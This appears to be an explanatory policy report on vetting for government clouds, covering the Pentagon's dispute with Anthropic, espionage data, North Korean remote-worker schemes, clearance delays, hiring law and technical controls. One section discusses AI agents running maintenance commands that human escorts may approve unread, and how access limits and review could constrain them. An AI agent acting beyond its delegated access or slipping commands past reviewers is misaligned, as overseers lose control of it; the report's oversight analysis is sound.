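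### Does a power against sabotage fit an American supplier?

Anthropic would pass most of the tests that governments use for cloud suppliers. It is an American company with a facility clearance, and its models had approval for controlled data at IL4 and IL5. The Pentagon's objection was that the company might refuse to allow some uses of its models.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This can be a serious concern, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether a system will refuse an order.

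However, section 3252 is a poor fit for this problem. Congress passed it in 2010 out of fear that suppliers in a global market could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Anthropic did not hide its restrictions as a saboteur would hide a defect. It told the Pentagon about them and offered to help it move to another supplier. Officials were also discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company within weeks of the designation, and the judge cited news reports that the NSA had started using it. This is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its products.

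FASCSA gives the government a better argument, because "any person" includes an American company. But the D.C. Circuit's reading is broad. Many suppliers limit what their products will do, and under this reading such a limit can count as a security risk even if the supplier is open about it and means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat. The trade association CCIA similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

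The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but the government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not have covered cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor, such as when another company's product contains Claude. This is the government's best argument for using a special power, but Michael did not make it in his memorandum. The California judge thought existing rules on subcontractors could probably handle the problem, and found no sign that the Pentagon had considered them.

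A contract rule would address the Pentagon's concern more directly. President Trump's June memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people saw the policy as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Companies can read such a rule before they bid, and the government can enforce it without accusing them of sabotage.

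### When an AI agent does the maintenance

The Pentagon's staffing rules were written for human administrators. An AI agent can now read logs, find a fault and repair it, but it has no citizenship and nobody can run a background investigation on it. No published American rule seems to settle who must be vetted when an agent does the work.

NIST's catalogue of security controls comes closest to covering AI agents, because it defines a "user" to include a computer process acting on a person's behalf. On that reading, an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. Rafael, the Brazilian engineer with a Tier 2 investigation, could not get around the rules at IL5 by having an agent open a customer's files. An American colleague with the right investigation could use the same agent to open them and would be responsible for what it did.

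The colleague would then be much like one of Microsoft's digital escorts, approving commands they had not worked out themselves. An agent can suggest hundreds of commands in the time a person needs to read a few, so the colleague will be tempted to approve them unread. The provider could test repairs on a copy of the system first, record which model suggested each change, and require a person to review any risky command.

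The June 2026 edition of the Pentagon's cloud guide reportedly bars foreign engineers from dictating repairs to an American escort. It is not clear that the guide would bar an AI agent from doing the same, even if one of those engineers had helped train the agent's model.

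## Do nationality rules reduce risk, and what do they cost?

The argument for keeping foreign engineers off a government cloud depends on three claims:

1. Some governments can force certain people to steal data or sabotage a system for them.
2. An employer can't reliably tell which of its staff are under this pressure.
3. Keeping those people away from the system removes the opening.

The argument would exclude even a loyal, honest engineer because of what a government could force her to do. But it justifies excluding people from only some countries. The Pentagon's U.S.-person rule also excludes Irish and Canadian engineers, and few people expect Ireland to force an engineer to spy on the United States. The case for excluding them is mostly practical. A provider can check a passport or green card more easily than it can rank every country by risk, and American investigators can examine someone's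 background more easily if that person has lived in the United States rather than abroad.

### Whom can a foreign state force?

The claim about compulsion is strongest for people who live in the country concerned, because its police can detain them, take their laptops or stop them from leaving, whatever their citizenship.

If a Chinese engineer moves to Dublin, her government has much less power over her. Its strongest remaining hold on her is probably through her parents in Chengdu, which doesn't depend on her passport. If she later becomes an American, she loses her Chinese citizenship, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality, but her parents are still in Chengdu. A citizenship rule would then admit her, while excluding a Chinese citizen who grew up in Canada and has no relatives in China.

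Investigators for US security clearances ask each applicant about relatives, contacts and property abroad, and officials judge whether anyone could use these ties to put pressure on the applicant. This assesses that risk more directly than checking nationality does, but it takes months.

Coercion seems to be rare among Americans who spy. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Seven of the 68 who began before 1980 had coercion among their motives, but it was not the main motive of anyone who began later. Herbig gives two reasons for the decline: the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain, and blackmail over homosexuality lost much of its force. Among those who began in 1990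 or later, money was the most common strong motive, at 28%, followed by divided loyalties at 22%.

Spies facing prison have good reason to claim that they were coerced, which makes the low figures for coercion more convincing. But the figures cover Americans, most of whom lived in the United States, so they are little help in judging whether an engineer in Shanghai might be coerced.

### What the espionage data can compare

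Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, 23 (34%) were naturalised citizens, who make up less than a tenth of all US citizens. A citizens-only rule would still have admitted all 209 people in the study, including these 23, because the study covers only Americans. The data therefore can't show whether foreigners are more likely to spy.

Foreign ties are common among native-born spies too. Nineteen of the 44 native-born Americans in the recent group had business or personal connections abroad. Of the 30 people for whom divided loyalties played any part, 13 were native-born.

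One American in the study, Benjamin Bishop, was a retired army officer with a Top Secret clearance who worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command. He began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information, including some about nuclear war plans. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, so he changed her name on the forms to a man's. Another, Ana Montes, spied for Cuba for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. These cases support the claim that employers struggle to detect spies, but they struggle just as much when the spy is a citizen.

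*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, counts 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Each year, about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was an identified spy, about six times the rate of 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. Cato generally favours immigration, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

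But the comparison is a poor guide to the risk from cloud staff. It groups people by birthplace, so its foreign-born group includes naturalised citizens, whom the Pentagon's rules admit. It counts only people who were caught, and if investigators look harder at Chinese-born scientists, they will catch more of them. Arms-export offences also make up more than half of the cases. Many of the Mexican-born offenders, for example, had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals.

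The risk per person is also very small. If a provider employed 1,000 foreign-born engineers for ten years, the chance that one of them would be identified as a spy would be about 1 in 220 at Nowrasteh's rate, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for 1,000 native-born engineers. The true figures for a government cloud must be higher, because foreign intelligence services have more reason to approach an administrator than most other workers, and some spies are never caught. Nobody has published a rate for administrators. The case for excluding foreigners therefore depends more on how much damage a single spy could do than on how often foreigners spy.

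### North Koreans with American identities

Excluding foreigners works only if the employer knows who is doing the work. In 2023, a technology company in Virginia advertised a programming job for US citizens only. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, from Maryland, showed his driver's licence and US passport in an online interview and got the job. The company assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration contract to work on software that government agencies use to manage sensitive information about national defence.

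According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, Vong then installed remote-access software on his work laptop so that a man in Shenyang, China, could do the job with his login. The man was probably North Korean. The FAA had authorised an identity card for Vong that gave access to government buildings and systems. The arrangement lasted about four months. Vong obtained jobs at at least 13 companies in similar ways, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

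The citizenship check correctly identified Vong as a citizen, but someone else was writing the software. A deeper background investigation might have revealed that he had invented his degree and 16 years of experience, but it could not have established who would be using his laptop.

Other schemes rely on stolen identities. In April 2026, a court sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to more than seven. They and their partners had used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote workers hired at over 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Employers posted laptops to addresses in the United States, where helpers connected devices that let someone abroad control the laptops. One overseas worker took files from a California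 defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including some marked as controlled under the arms-export rules.

*Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some members of the group used background-check firms to find Americans whose identities they wanted to steal. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Lyngaas that staffing agencies increasingly vouch for such workers without realising it, and that some workers join subcontractors to reach larger companies with government contracts. The schemes continue. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

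The main aim of these schemes is to earn money for the North Korean government, and prosecutors did not accuse Vong or the Wangs of sabotage. But a spy could have used the same access. To prevent this, employers need to make sure the person they hired is the one doing the work, for example by handing over equipment face to face, checking for remote-control devices, or requiring staff to work in a guarded office. A login token alone wouldn't have stopped Vong, because he could have left it plugged into his laptop.

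An employer that openly hires an engineer in Bangalore at least knows where she is and can limit and log her work accordingly, but it can't do this if it mistakenly believes an engineer working abroad is in Maryland.

### The wait for a cleared engineer

A contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to 2026 figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. The investigation takes less than half of that time. For a Secret clearance, it takes 59 days, and officials then take another 117 to decide.

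The government's Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports much shorter times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*: 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 40 for moderate-risk ones. But these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest 10% of cases. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process.

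The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people start work on a preliminary decision, before a final one, although only about half of agencies supplied data last quarter. A cloud provider can also give new hires work on its commercial service while they wait. The delay is most harmful when a cleared specialist resigns, because the provider may need more than six months to replace her. The Pentagon's June 2026 cloud guide could make delays worse by sending many more engineers for a Tier 3 investigation, the kind officials use for Secret clearances.

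ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 industry employees are in the government's continuous vetting programme. They do every kind of defence work, from building submarines to guarding gates, and hardly any of them know how a particular provider's storage service works internally. The provider therefore usually has to train someone who already has a clearance or wait for a trained employee to get one.

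### Five people for one seat

A cloud needs someone available at all hours. If each person works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, allowing for holidays, illness and training, they work 1,840 hours. Filling one position for all 8,760 hours in a year then takes 4.8 people, or about five.

Suppose a provider wants a storage specialist, a network specialist and a database specialist on duty at all times. It needs 15 people, who together cost $3 million a year if each costs $200,000 in pay, benefits and overheads. Keeping one Microsoft escort on duty around the clock at the advertised starting wage of $18 an hour would have cost about $158,000 a year in wages, with the foreign specialists already on the payroll.

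A global provider normally staffs its systems overnight by passing work from Seattle to Bangalore to Dublin, so that everyone works in the daytime. It still needs about five people to keep each position filled around the clock, but they serve all its customers. If a government allows only its own citizens or residents to do the work, the provider has to staff a second rota with them.

If a service rarely fails, a provider can reduce the cost by having its specialists take turns being on call instead of sitting at a desk all night. It could also hire Americans in Dublin or Sydney to cover the American night, because the Pentagon's U.S.-person rule depends on legal status. Even so, a company with 40 engineers will find it much harder to spare 15 than Microsoft or Amazon would, so the rules probably favour large providers.

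Nationality rules can also make a system less safe. If the engineer who wrote a failing program is Indian, a U.S. person who knows it less well has to repair it, perhaps from a description over the phone. That may prolong an outage or delay the fix for a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

### When US employers may ask about citizenship

American employers can't hire only citizens just to be safe. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (8 U.S.C. § 1324b) bans employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Employers may still prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen.

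A provider may therefore reserve IL6 jobs for citizens, because the Pentagon requires it, but it can't reserve all its jobs for them just because it hopes to win an IL6 contract. It has more freedom to turn down engineers on temporary work visas, whom the ban on citizenship discrimination generally doesn't protect. The ban does protect permanent residents such as Rafael, the Brazilian with a green card, but they lose that protection if they don't apply for US citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. They still count as U.S. persons under the export rules.

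This causes trouble for employers who want to be cautious about the December 2025 ban on access from adversarial countries. If the ban depends on location, it doesn't require them to exclude a Chinese citizen who has a green card and lives in Virginia, and they would need another legal basis to do so. Screening for family ties is even riskier because US law also bans discrimination by national origin. An employer that rejected an American because her parents live in Chengdu could face a claim, but the government can consider such ties when it decides whether to grant a clearance.

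Several companies have gone further than the export rules require. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had made permanent residents show a valid foreign passport before they could start work. The export rules treat all permanent residents as U.S. persons, so General Motors did not need to see a passport. Aero Precision, a firearm manufacturer, hired only citizens and permanent residents. The Justice Department pointed out that the arms-export rules also allow companies to hire refugees and people granted asylum.

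The department has since changed its priorities. It had sued SpaceX for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, which the company denied. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) reported that the department moved to drop the case in February 2025. A judge dismissed it permanently a few days later, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*. Recent settlements have mostly involved employers who favoured foreign workers on visas. In July 2026, for example, a Texas consultancy agreed to pay the maximum penalty of $4,730 for a job advertisement open only to such workers, according to the Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits*.

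The statute hasn't changed, and workers can still bring their own complaints. But a provider that hires a foreigner by mistake could lose a Pentagon contract worth millions, while one that wrongly rejects a refugee risks a much smaller penalty. Employers therefore have a financial reason to exclude too many people, and they sometimes exclude Americans. A naturalised citizen alleged that a staffing company with no legal basis for a citizens-only rule withdrew its job offer after seeing her naturalisation certificate. The Justice Department closed her case with a letter of resolution in December 2025.

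### Free movement in Europe

EU law also restricts nationality rules, because the treaty right to free movement bans employers from discriminating between citizens of member states. A French cloud provider, for example, generally can't reject a Dutch engineer for not being French.

Governments can make exceptions for public security and for jobs in the public service, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets these exceptions narrowly. In 1998 and 2001, it ruled against Spain and Italy for reserving jobs in private security firms for their own citizens. A private cloud company's administrators are in a similar position to the guards at those firms. The exception is administrators who handle classified information, because governments have more freedom to set the terms for that work.

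A rule that admits all EU citizens avoids the problem, which may partly explain why the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act uses one. Free-movement law doesn't protect Lin, who is Chinese, but she may have rights under national law. Ireland's employment equality law covers nationality, so an employer there would need a legal justification for rejecting her because of her nationality.

### Controls that don't depend on nationality

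Technical controls can limit what staff do, whatever their nationality. For each of the three main harms, the table compares four such controls with a nationality rule.

| Control | Spying by an insider | Sabotage | Compulsion by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule | Excludes some possible spies, but not citizens who volunteer | Excludes some possible saboteurs, but not programmers who never log in | Reduces foreign pressure on staff, but not on the company |
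| Narrow, temporary access | Limits what one person can copy | Limits what one person can break | Limits what a compelled employee can reach |
| Two-person approval | Works if the approver sees the actual commands | Works if the approver also understands them | Works if the state can't reach both people or their employer |
| Customer-held keys | Strong protection for stored data | None | Strong protection for stored data |
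| Hardware-protected computing | Protects data in use, except from someone who can tamper with the server | Can reveal altered software, but can't prevent a shutdown | Helps unless the state can compel the maker of the chip or software |

Giving engineers only narrow, temporary access probably buys the most security for the money. If an engineer can open only one customer's database, and only for 30 minutes, a spy in that job has to steal the data in small pieces and leaves a log entry each time. The control costs little once the provider has built it, though someone has to decide how much access each repair needs. If the limits are too tight, engineers will keep asking for exceptions.

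Two-person approval is much more expensive. If a second specialist must be ready at any hour, each seat takes about ten people instead of five. A provider can save money by requiring approval only for dangerous commands, such as deleting backups or turning off logs. As with code review, it helps if the two people work in different countries.

Customer-held keys, as some sovereign clouds offer, stop outsiders from reading stored files but not from deleting them.

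Hardware-protected computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine with a key that the provider's administrators never receive. Before the customer sends any data, the processor produces a signed report on the software that has started. If an administrator has altered that software, the report won't match what the customer expects, and the customer's system can refuse to release its keys.

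This protection can fail too if an attacker has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone attaches a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. The provider therefore still needs to vet or escort people in the server room, even if it no longer has to trust every remote administrator with the data.

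None of the four controls works well in every emergency. The system that grants temporary access can itself fail, so providers usually keep a few emergency accounts that bypass it. Anyone holding one can do great damage before anyone else reads the logs, so the case for rules about people is strongest here. A provider could reserve these accounts for closely vetted staff whom adversaries can't easily reach, and let other engineers make limited, logged repairs. Keeping two such staff on duty at all times would take about ten employees, far fewer than a separate team for every service.
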